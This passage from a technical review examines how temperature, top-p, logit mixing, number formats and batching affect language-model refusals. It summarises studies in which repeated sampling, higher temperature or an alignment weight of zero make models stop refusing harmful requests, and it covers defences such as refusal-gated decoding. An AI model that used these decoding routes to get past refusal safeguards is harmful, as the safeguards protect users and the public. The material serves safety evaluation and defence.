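| Unchanged | 1.8% ($T=1$) | 1.8% ($w=1$) |
| Halved | 11.9% ($T=2$) | 21.3% ($w=0.5$) |
| Removed | towards 50% ($T$ very large) | 80% ($w=0$) |

The first token determines the outcome in this example, so sharpening each token has the same effect as sharpening the whole response. For longer replies the effects differ, and ordinary temperature doesn't produce the power distribution given by the formula for $p^*(y)^{1/T}$. Liu and colleagues face the same problem. Their exact formula would require a sum over all possible responses, so they approximate it by mixing the logits of the two models at each step, $w\,z^{\text{aligned}}+(1-w)\,z^{\text{ref}}$. This takes about twice the time and memory, because both models have to run.

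One example of the method uses Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, and a question about making a fake credit card. At $w=0$ the reply gives steps. At $w=1/6$ it disavows criminal activity but still gives a general overview. At $w=1$ it advises against the idea, and at $w=10$ it gives warnings that start to become incoherent.

Later work reduced the computation this adjustment takes. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains one model to match the mixed distribution and describes a way to keep adjusting it afterwards. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) runs a newly trained first layer alongside the original one, with a number that sets how strongly the alignment applies. At zero, the model behaves as it did before alignment training. The paper compares this number to a temperature setting. People would use the two in similar ways, but they lead to different distributions,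 as the table shows.

These systems complicate the view that alignment is a property of the weights alone, because the same weights produce either instructions or a warning depending on the decoding configuration. As with temperature, one could call the weights aligned only over a stated range, such as $w\ge1$.

### Training for the way a model will be used

The standard objective scores one ordinary sample from the model, but people often use a model differently, for instance by drawing several responses and keeping the best. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, represent any such procedure as a function that turns the model's distribution into another one, and ask which model would be best after the function is applied.

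Two of their procedures have simple formulas. Let $c$ be the share of the model's own responses that a response $y$ beats on reward. If someone draws $N$ responses and keeps the best, $y$ comes out with probability

$$N\,p(y)\,c^{\,N-1}$$

An attacker who retries until something harmful appears is in effect keeping the worst of $N$ responses, so the probability of keeping response $y$ is $N\,p(y)(1-c)^{N-1}$. For a response near the bottom of the ranking, $c$ is close to zero, so ten tries make it almost ten times as likely. The increase in the two-token example, from 1.8 to 17 percent, is about the same size.

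Balashankar and colleagues proved that the best model for any procedure is the solution to the ordinary training problem with a different reward. When an attacker gets four tries, a reward close to $-e^{-10c}$ worked well. This reward is nearly flat across most responses and drops steeply for the worst ones, so training concentrates on removing rare bad responses. When a user keeps the best of four responses, $e^{10c}$ worked well, and training concentrates on making some responses excellent.

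They tested this on Google's PaLM 2, with a larger PaLM 2 model as judge. Compared with the best existing methods, their models won up to 3 percent more often on helpfulness and up to 8 percent more often on summaries when users kept the best of four draws. Against repeated attacks on harmlessness, the gain was up to 5 percent. These gains are modest. More importantly, rewards that are optimal or nearly so for a single draw were not optimal for four, so the best weights depend on how people will decode from them. The theorem also covers temperature, but the experiments didn't test it.

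Tomihari and Sato approached the problem from the other side and trained the effect of a decoding procedure into the weights. If the reward for a response is the reference model's own log-probability, $r(y)=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the optimum becomes

$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

which is the power distribution with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$. They therefore drew samples from the power distribution once, fine-tuned the model on them, and then sampled from it normally. On reasoning tasks the result could match or beat power sampling at a much lower running cost.

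Karan and Du had already found that power sampling from a base model, without any training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems and did better on a programming test. Together these results show that similar behaviour can come from a base model with an elaborate sampler or a retrained model with ordinary sampling. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which system produced them. Running the system with ordinary sampling would reveal this, because only the retrained model would keep the improvement.

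### When training and serving use different arithmetic

Reinforcement learning for large models usually runs the same weights in two programs. An inference engine optimised for speed generates the responses, then a separate trainer recomputes each token's probability and adjusts the weights. At identical weights, the two programs "are intended to represent the same policy" (*Where Rounding Happens Matters*, 2026), but differences in numerical precision, code and order of addition make their probabilities disagree slightly.

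The trainer and the inference engine differ little on average, but they can differ a lot on individual tokens. In training runs on a small Qwen model, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) records differences of up to about 1 in a token's log-probability, so one program gave the token up to about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. In a greedy response from a larger model, the inference engine wrote "The problem states that", where the trainer would have put a colon and a new line after "states".

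This harms training because the responses come from one distribution and the adjustments assume another. The usual correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the inference engine's. Thinking Machines Lab compared three versions of the same training run on mathematics problems:

- With no correction, the reward collapsed partway through. The training loss spiked at around step 318, together with the KL divergence between the two programs.
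- With importance weighting, training went smoothly, and the divergence stayed at about 0.001 with occasional spikes.
- With bit-identical arithmetic in both programs, which required operations whose results don't depend on how many requests share a batch, the divergence was exactly zero and training also went smoothly.

The zero-mismatch study found the same thing in a larger experiment, which compared training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ordinary inference engine and with one that matched the trainer exactly. With the ordinary engine, the reward on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with the matched engine it reached 0.534. Since the arithmetic was the only difference, this is strong evidence that rounding alone can ruin a training run.

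Researchers disagree about how the mismatch develops. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it grows as training proceeds, so that lowering the learning rate on a schedule helps. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates two causes: rounding differences, and the lag that appears when the inference engine keeps using old weights after the trainer has updated them. In its experiments, the rounding differences stayed roughly constant while the lag grew. The runs lasted only 40 steps on small models, so they can't rule out slower growth in the rounding differences. Even a constant difference lowered accuracy. With an inference engine that used 8-bit numbers and no correction, test accuracy ended at 26.4 percent, compared with 46.5 percent for an ordinary 16-bit engine.

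Importance weighting improves the model's weights as judged by the trainer's probabilities, but users receive text from the inference engine, for which the same weights may not be the best. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this remaining problem the "deployment gap" in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Their remedy is to replace the usual number format, BF16, with the more precise FP16. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16. With the finer steps, the trainer and the inference engine agreed much more closely.

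The zero-mismatch study measured this gap in a small model. After early updates, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one the reward should have produced, compared with none when the arithmetic was matched.

### Which distribution did training shape?

Reinforcement learning of this kind directly shapes the distribution from which the inference engine samples responses, as the trainer computes it. Researchers often sample at temperature 1 with no truncation, as Li and colleagues and *Stale but Stable* (2026) did. *Stale but Stable* explains that if the inference engine used top-p, the trainer would assign probability to tokens that the engine could never draw. Alternatively, researchers can copy the engine's truncation into the trainer, so that both programs exclude the same tokens and training shapes the truncated distribution.

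Reinforcement learning often scores only samples drawn at temperature 1. That is a better reason than mathematical neatness to treat temperature 1 as the model's own configuration.

Truncation during training could leave harmful behaviour in place. Suppose a developer trains the two-token model further by drawing eight responses to the request at a time and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. At temperature 1 with no truncation, about 13.5 percent of the groups contain a compliant reply, and training makes such replies less likely. With top-p at 0.95, every reply is a refusal. If all refusals earn the same reward, none is above average and the weights don't change. The logit gap stays at 4, so a service that later runs the model at temperature 2 gets 11.9 percent compliance, even with top-p still at 0.95.

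Services use settings that differ from those in training. For one small DeepSeek model, the recommended settings are temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Qi, Liu and colleagues used these to measure its benchmark scores. They switched to temperature 1 without top-p to compare the inference engine's distribution with the trainer's, because the recommended settings would have made the two incomparable.

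For a finished model, a change in temperature usually matters far more than a change in arithmetic. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how far each logit differed between the two programs in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences were bounded and concentrated near zero. Even a shift of 0.1 in the two-token example would raise compliance only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent at temperature 1, while doubling the temperature has the same effect as a shift of 2. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, and Yu and colleagues found that the logits occasionally differed much more.

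## Whether refusals hold when temperature and top-p change

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only the decoding settings could undo refusals in the open models of the time, a problem Howard and colleagues later tried to fix. Results for newer models are more mixed, partly because "refusals fail at high temperature" can mean several things. A model might carry out more harmful requests on average. It might become less consistent, refusing a request once and carrying out the same request the next time. Or its text might become incoherent, so that it neither refuses nor helps.

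A model's average rate of compliance with harmful requests and the stability of its refusals can change separately. Suppose a test sends each of 100 harmful requests to a model 20 times. One model always complies with six of the requests and always refuses the other 94. Another complies with every request 6 percent of the time. Both have an average compliance rate of 6 percent, but the second model will both comply and refuse at least once on about 71 percent of the requests ($1-0.94^{20}\approx0.71$). A user who keeps retrying can get the second model to help with nearly any request.

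### Decisions become less stable

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections. He used temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 with five seeds each and no truncation, so every model answered every prompt 20 times. Another language model, acting as a judge, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen then calculated a stability index for each prompt:

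$$\text{SSI}(p)=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of replies with label $c$, and $N$ is 20. The index is 1 when all the replies get the same label. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if the index is below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of the 20 replies get the same label.

Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of prompts flipped, meaning that at least one of the 20 replies got a different label from the others. Only 6.7 to 12.0 percent were unstable, so most of the flipping prompts had just a few odd replies. These figures mix the effect of changing the temperature with that of changing the seed. Larsen therefore also counted flips among the five replies at each temperature:

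| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

All four models flip more often at temperature 1 than under greedy decoding. Llama's rate more than quadruples, while Qwen 3's rises by about half and is nearly flat from a temperature of 0.3 onwards.

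The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, so the flips there have other causes. Small numerical variations between runs cause some of them, and the judge causes others. The judge for these comparisons between models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at temperature 1, so its labels varied. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy replies to each of 154 prompts, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it alone would have produced about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips. Llama gave identical replies to 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on only one. Llama's rise from 5.1 to 23.6 percent is therefore the most reliable result in the table, although the judge may be less consistent on the more varied replies at temperature 1.

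The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. For the two models whose replies both judges labelled, Larsen's other judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1 percent of replies. When Larsen kept only the replies on which they agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. The flips that disappeared weren't necessarily errors, since judges are most likely to disagree about borderline replies.

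Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average flip rate across the four models from 24.9 to 11.4 percent, so more than half of the prompts with flips only alternated between a refusal and a partial answer.

Stability varies widely with the subject of the request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 requests for copyrighted material. Their average stability index was 0.568, 89.3 percent of them were unstable, and the compliance rate was 45.9 percent. Requests about hacking averaged 0.862, and the 15 prompts about self-harm averaged 0.990, with none unstable. Larsen suggests that the instability on copyright requests reflects models' uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Copyright requests make up about an eighth of the collection, so a set of prompts without them would probably have given a noticeably lower flip rate.

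Larsen also found that prompts with more compliance were less stable, and he interprets this as models wavering on borderline requests. Part of this correlation follows from how the index is defined, because a prompt that the model always refuses has an index of 1, and a prompt that it sometimes but not always complies with has a lower one.

Howard and colleagues measured stability in another way. They counted how many greedily refused prompts produced a coherent non-refusal in ten tries. The figures for temperature 2 given earlier were high, but many refusals already failed this test at temperature 1:

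| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Llama is the most stable model here at temperature 1, but it had the highest flip rate in Larsen's test at the same temperature. The two studies used different prompts and truncation settings, and Larsen also counted partial answers, so neither ranking depends on the weights alone.

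The same models look much better when judged on a single reply. At temperature 2, between 84 and 98 percent of greedy refusals survived as coherent refusals, depending on the model and the set of prompts, with an average of 91.9 percent. A user who asks once will usually get a refusal, but one who asks ten times has a fair chance of getting something else.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at six temperatures between 0 and 1. A panel of six models judged the replies, which numbered about 322,000. The paper reports the attack success rate, the usual measure of average harm, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. It also reports a flip rate, DFR, which measures how unstable the decisions are. For the more vulnerable models, DFR rose sharply with temperature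 and reached 53.0 percent at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

The 53.0 percent can't be compared directly with Larsen's 23.6 percent, because a flip rate depends on how many replies the tester draws. If a model has a 5 percent chance of complying with a request, the tester will see a flip about 23 percent of the time in five replies and 64 percent of the time in twenty.

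### Average harm changes less

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they begin a refusal or a compliant answer. In the earlier example, where "Sorry" was 4 logits ahead of "Sure", raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased compliance from 1.8 to 11.9 percent. For a request where "Sure" is 4 logits ahead, the same change lowers compliance from 98.2 to 88.1 percent. If a test had equal numbers of both kinds of request, the average compliance rate would stay at 50 percent, but the model's decisions on each request would vary much more between samples.

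Of the four temperatures Larsen tested, temperature 1 had the lowest compliance rate, at 3.0 percent. One would instead expect a small rise, because real test sets contain many more requests that models refuse. Larsen suggests that the model may have produced less coherent text that didn't engage with the request, but he did not measure coherence. The balancing effect could also explain the result, because requests that a model carries out under greedy decoding can only move towards refusal. Models complied with nearly half of the copyright requests, so the collection contained plenty of requests that could move this way.

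Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, give the clearest evidence that raising the temperature can increase average harm. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary questions and answers with no safety-related content, repeating each training run with five seeds. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model carried out at temperatures 0 and 0.7, using min-p of 0.1 at the higher temperature. The average for the Llama models was always higher at 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

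The increase in Llama's compliance was small compared with the variation between training runs. In one case, models that differed only in training seed carried out between 73 and 82 percent of the requests at temperature 0.7. The ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with only one fine-tuned model could have reached the opposite conclusion. These models had also already lost many of their refusals at the lower temperature. The increase suggests that their remaining refusals had smaller logit gaps than their compliant answers, and the result may not apply to a model whose safety training is intact.

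Howard and colleagues measured how often models refused requests labelled harmful and answered those labelled harmless. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct decisions fell from 93.7 to 89.7 percent on one set of prompts and from 83.8 to 82.4 percent on another. Incoherent replies counted as errors, so these modest drops overstate how much worse the model's decisions became. High temperature mainly weakens refusals and rarely turns a harmless answer into a harmful one. For requests that the seven models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7 to 1.4 percent of replies at temperature 2 were harmful.

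Prasad and Pal also studied whether temperature does more damage to a quantized model. Companies often quantize models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. In the notation used earlier, quantization changes the weights $\theta$, while temperature changes the decoding settings $\lambda$. They tested every model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Moving to 4 bits kept the attack success rate the same or lowered it for seven of the nine models. SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safety, had the worst result, with its rate rising from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

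They then tested whether quantization and a higher temperature did more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if quantization alone added 4 points to the attack success rate and a higher temperature alone added 3, a combined increase of more than 7 would show that the two compound. An index of this excess ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly below zero, so the two changes did not systematically make each other worse. A tester who knows how temperature affects the original model therefore has some basis for predicting how it affects the quantized one. Weak models still need to be tested after quantization, because the SmolLM3 result came from quantization itself.

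Comparing these averages across studies is not a reliable way to estimate how much harm a one-unit increase in temperature causes, because the studies differ in their prompts, their judges and whether they count a partial answer as a success. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* argues that many conclusions about relative safety come from comparing attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. The direction of a change within one study is more informative than a difference between two studies.

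### Top-p and the point where text breaks down

At a high enough temperature, a model stops producing usable text. Howard and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose standard settings include top-p at 0.9 but no top-k limit. An automatic detector flagged 70.5 percent of the model's replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97 percent at temperature 2. The detector checked for signs such as very improbable stretches of text, heavy repetition and too few dictionary words.

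Top-p can fail to remove nonsensical tokens at higher temperatures. Suppose one sensible token is 15 logits ahead of 50,000 nonsensical ones. At temperature 1, the sensible token has a probability of 98.5 percent, so top-p at 0.9 removes everything else. At temperature 1.5, the gap shrinks to 10 and the sensible token's probability falls to about 31 percent. If the software applies temperature first, top-p then needs about 42,800 of the nonsensical tokens to reach a total of 90 percent. A top-k limit of 20 would keep only 19 of them, and the sensible token would have a probability of 99.9 percent. The six other models in the study used top-k at 20 or 64 as well as top-p, which probably explains why they stayed coherent.

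With top-p alone, nearly all of Llama's replies at temperature 2 were gibberish, so they contained no usable instructions even when the model failed to refuse. P-less sampling, a truncation rule that adapts to the distribution and has no threshold for the user to set, kept the text coherent at that temperature, so a failure to refuse could be useful to someone. With p-less sampling, 15.6 percent of the prompts that Llama refused under greedy decoding produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. Better truncation can therefore make a high temperature more dangerous, even though it removes unlikely tokens.

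Incoherent text also complicates the statistics, because it counts as safe when a test measures compliance and as a failure when a test measures refusals. Howard and colleagues avoid this by sorting replies into coherent refusals, coherent non-refusals, and degenerate or unclear replies.

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of top-p. Larsen turned truncation off, and Howard and colleagues gave each model one fixed truncation scheme. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied temperature, top-p and top-k for two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, that reason before answering. Safety got worse as temperature rose, while top-p and top-k had no significant effect. This fits the earlier finding that alignment training leaves few plausible tokens for truncation to remove. But two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the Llama result shows that top-p and top-k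 can behave very differently once the temperature is well above 1.

### Why sampling threatens the opening words

Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mostly over the first few tokens of a reply. Refusals also tend to begin with the same words. Howard and colleagues report that, under greedy decoding, 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen 2.5 gave to one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I".

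This concentration makes refusals vulnerable to sampling because the model has to keep to the refusal through a short opening in which each token is drawn separately. At temperature 2, 43 percent of Qwen 2.5's replies to prompts it refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. That is the rate one would expect if each draw matched the greedy choice about 87 percent of the time, since all four would then match about 57 percent of the time ($0.87^4\approx0.57$).

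A reply can depart from the usual refusal opening and still refuse. About half of the replies that departed from it used other refusal wording. The other half, around 21 percent of all replies, didn't match any refusal opening on the researchers' list. On the same set of prompts, 93.4 percent of the refusals given under greedy decoding remained refusals at temperature 2. At least two thirds of the unmatched replies must therefore have declined in some other way.

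Whether a model refuses after a compliant opening depends on how far into the reply its safety training has an effect. Suppose sampling at a high temperature produces a compliant opening 12 percent of the time. If the model never switches to a refusal, it complies with 12 percent of requests. If it has a 30 percent chance of switching at each of the next five sentences, it fully complies with only about 2 percent ($0.12\times0.7^5$). Models with shallow safety training are closer to the first case, because after the opening their token probabilities resemble those of the base model.

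Other evidence suggests that sampling interferes with a decision the model has already reached. Howard and colleagues read the internal activations of all seven models at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. A simple linear classifier could predict from these activations whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, it scored the refused one higher more than 99 percent of the time. The activations at that point depend only on the weights and the prompt, so temperature can't affect them, but it does affect whether the reply follows the decision.

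Some internal features are active when Qwen 2.5 refuses. In the first few tokens of a reply, these features were active less often at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, while comparison features that occur as often as the refusal features did not change. Each sampled token feeds into the next computation, so a change in the opening words can weaken both the text of the refusal and the internal signal to refuse.

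### Keeping the greedy refusal

The regular openings that make refusals fragile also make them easy to recognise early. Howard and colleagues use this in a method called refusal-gated decoding, which tries to keep greedy refusals while still sampling everything else at a high temperature. It works as follows:

1. The system starts a greedy reply to the prompt. After each token, it compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. "I" is still compatible with "I cannot", so the greedy reply continues.
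2. As soon as the text no longer fits any opening on the list, the system throws it away and samples a new reply from the original prompt at the high temperature.
3. If the text matches a refusal opening and continues to the end, the system returns the greedy reply.

The list combines standard refusal phrases with openings that the researchers collected from each model's own refusals. They kept a new opening only if at least 98 percent of the training replies that began with it were refusals. This added 2 to 20 openings per model.

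At temperature 2, the method raised the average share of greedy refusals that held from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. It also lowered the share of prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. For prompts that the model didn't refuse, the typical waiting time rose by only 2.2 to 4.3 percent, because the system usually dropped the greedy attempt after two or three tokens and reused its stored computation for the prompt. Generating a full greedy reply first would have nearly doubled the waiting time. A variant that also used the classifier on internal activations added at most 0.5 percent to the waiting time.

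Most of the remaining failures came from refusals with unusual wording. For Qwen 2.5, about 20 percent of greedy refusals didn't match the list and went to ordinary sampling, where about a fifth of them became non-refusals. For Llama, only 2.5 percent didn't match the list, but 40 percent of those became non-refusals.

The method relies on the greedy reply as the right guide to what a model should do. Howard and colleagues call it "the model's own refusal decision". But greedy decoding is only one configuration, and it can produce a refusal when most of the probability is on complying, as in the earlier example with ten compliant openings. The gate refuses in that case. When the greedy reply complies, the gate uses ordinary sampling, which might still produce a refusal. The gate therefore leans towards refusal whenever the two disagree, which is sensible for dangerous requests. If the model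 wrongly refuses a harmless request under greedy decoding, however, the gate makes it repeat that mistake almost every time.

The gate is part of the decoding configuration and doesn't change the weights. A service that uses it has lower compliance rates at temperature 2, but someone who downloads the same weights and samples from them directly gets none of the benefit.

### Models that reason before answering

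Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, so their first sampled tokens are part of the reasoning rather than the reply. Sampling can change the direction of that reasoning long before the model begins to answer or refuse.

To study how much the reasoning matters, Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer separately in replies by DeepSeek-R1 family models to harmful requests. On a set of direct requests, about 4 percent of the replies with safe reasoning ended in an unsafe answer, compared with about 61 percent of those with unsafe reasoning. Of the arrangements the team tried, forcing the models to answer without reasoning made them safest.

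To measure safety under sampling, they drew $K=5$ replies per prompt and scored each one as safe ($s_i=1$) or unsafe ($s_i=0$). Safe@1 is the average, and Safe@K counts a prompt only if all five replies are safe:

$$\text{Safe@1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i,\qquad \text{Safe@}K=\prod_{i=1}^{K}s_i$$

As temperature rose to 1.2, Safe@K for the 7-billion-weight model fell from 30 percent to below 20 percent. Safe@K responds to instability as well as to average harm. Suppose a model always answers half of the prompts safely and always answers the rest unsafely. Safe@1 and Safe@K are both 50 percent. If it instead answers every prompt safely half of the time, Safe@1 is still 50 percent, but the expected Safe@K is only about 3 percent. The fall in Safe@K alone therefore can't show how much of the change came from an increase in average harm.

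Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, agree that safety deteriorates during reasoning. Their method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide, before it starts to reason, whether to refuse. They first train a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safer model, such as the same model with its reasoning turned off. They then use the classifier's scores to adjust how the reasoning model represents a prompt internally, and train the reasoning model to refuse harmful requests immediately. They use the classifier only during training.

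Across six models with 4 to 14 billion weights, PreSafe cut the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 26–67 percent to 2.9–7.1 percent. On a harder set of disguised requests, the rate fell from over 50 percent to 14–25 percent. These experiments tested a training method, so they are only indirect evidence about temperature. Deciding whether to refuse before reasoning could make refusals more reliable under sampling, because the model no longer has to get through a long chain of sampled reasoning first. It could also make them less reliable, because the whole refusal may then depend on the first few tokens, as it does in ordinary chat models. Which effect is larger depends on how big a logit gap the training creates at the point of decision, and a test at several temperatures would measure the net effect directly.

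### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the models in these experiments are small. A dash in the table means the study gives no clear result for that effect.

| Study | Models | Temperatures | Average harm | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Four, 7–12 billion weights | 0 to 1 | Lowest at 1 | Falls | – |
| Howard and colleagues | Seven, about 2–27 billion | 0 to 2 | Rises slightly, for Llama | Falls | Llama breaks down with top-p alone |
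| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | 0 to 1 | Changes modestly | Falls sharply in vulnerable models | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two reasoning models, 7 and 8 billion | Up to 1.2 | Rises | Falls | – |
| Fraser and colleagues | Two after fine-tuning, 1 and 7 billion | 0 and 0.7 | Rises for Llama, not for Mistral | – | – |

The loss of stability is the best supported of the three effects because it appears in several model families and with different prompts and judges. The evidence for a general rise in average harm is weak. Incoherence depends so much on truncation that it can't be predicted from temperature alone.

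None of these studies varied the temperature of a current frontier model. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested 12 reasoning models under greedy decoding and under each developer's usual sampling settings. The full DeepSeek-R1 and experimental models from Google and Moonshot were among the leading models in early 2025, but much more capable ones have since replaced them. The comparison is also unreliable because the greedy tests used all 310 direct requests and the sampling tests used only 60 of them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.7 percent for safety with greedy decoding and 93.7 percent with sampling, but the smaller set may have been easier.

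The sampled replies are still informative, because Safe@1 and Safe@K came from the same 60 requests. At temperature 1, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 gave safe replies 72.7 percent of the time (Safe@1), but all five replies were safe for only 41.7 percent of the requests (Safe@K). For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 93.7 and 78.3 percent. Large models therefore also made unstable decisions, at least at that time.

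Newer and larger models might have wider logit gaps on dangerous requests, which would protect them at moderate temperatures. The evidence on size is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family were safer. All five sampled replies were safe for 11.7 percent of the direct requests with the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, and for 78.3 percent with the full model. Howard and colleagues measured the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that each model still refused at temperature 2. Among their three Gemma models, the largest had the highest share on all three sets of prompts. But Qwen 3.8 27B, the largest of the seven models they tested, had the lowest share of all on two of the sets.

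## Why greedy decoding can answer the same prompt differently

In Larsen's test, the same weights and prompt often gave different replies under greedy decoding, even though it involves no random draws. Differences like these usually start with rounding, which can change the top token at one step and therefore the rest of the reply.

### From rounding to a different reply

Computers store most fractions in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. Adding 23.4 to 1230 gives 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which rounds to 1270. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and adding that to 1230 gives 1276.8, which rounds to 1280.

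The order of addition also changes the result in the 16-bit format BF16. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078. Starting with 1 gives exactly 1, because rounding removes each small number as it is added. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

Each logit depends on many sums, some with thousands of terms. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. Each type of calculation has its own small program, called a kernel. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each sum across several cores and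 then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result. The order therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

The small differences pass through the model's layers and shift the logits. Usually the same token remains the most likely, but Yuan and colleagues show a case where it didn't. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run with the same prompt, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, one rounding step could have closed the gap.

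If batching changes every logit by at most $\varepsilon$, the top token can change only where the gap between the two highest logits is at most $2\varepsilon$, because the leading token's logit can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up's can rise by at most $\varepsilon$.

Once one token has changed, the model continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, and then again on a server with varying batches, generating 512 tokens per reply. The two versions of a reply typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. After the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

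These small shifts matter more under greedy decoding than under sampling. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of "know" fell by about 3 percentage points. At temperature 1 the model would choose "know" almost as often as before, but under greedy decoding it goes from always choosing it to never choosing it. People often set the temperature to 0 to make replies repeatable, but at that setting, when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can change which one the model chooses.

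### Why thread timing is usually not the cause

Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation for varying replies, which is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the kernel adds their results as they arrive. As an example of this explanation, it quotes Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the order of addition to "thread scheduling".

In its main test of this explanation, the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits every time. The cores worked in parallel, so if their timing affected the result, some repeats should have differed. Timing matters only for kernels that use "atomic adds", in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Running a trained language model normally requires no such kernels.

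A server can therefore be deterministic even though its users see varying replies. If it received the same requests again, grouped into the same batches, every user would get the same reply. But each user controls only their own request, and the rest of the batch changes in ways they can't predict. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect of batching by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although each stayed the same when the lab repeated the calculation.

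Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text alone twice before testing the effect of batches, and the top token never changed between the two runs. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 all produced exactly the same pattern of logit shifts, probably because the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three. The variation therefore comes from switching between a few fixed ways of doing the calculation, each of which is repeatable.

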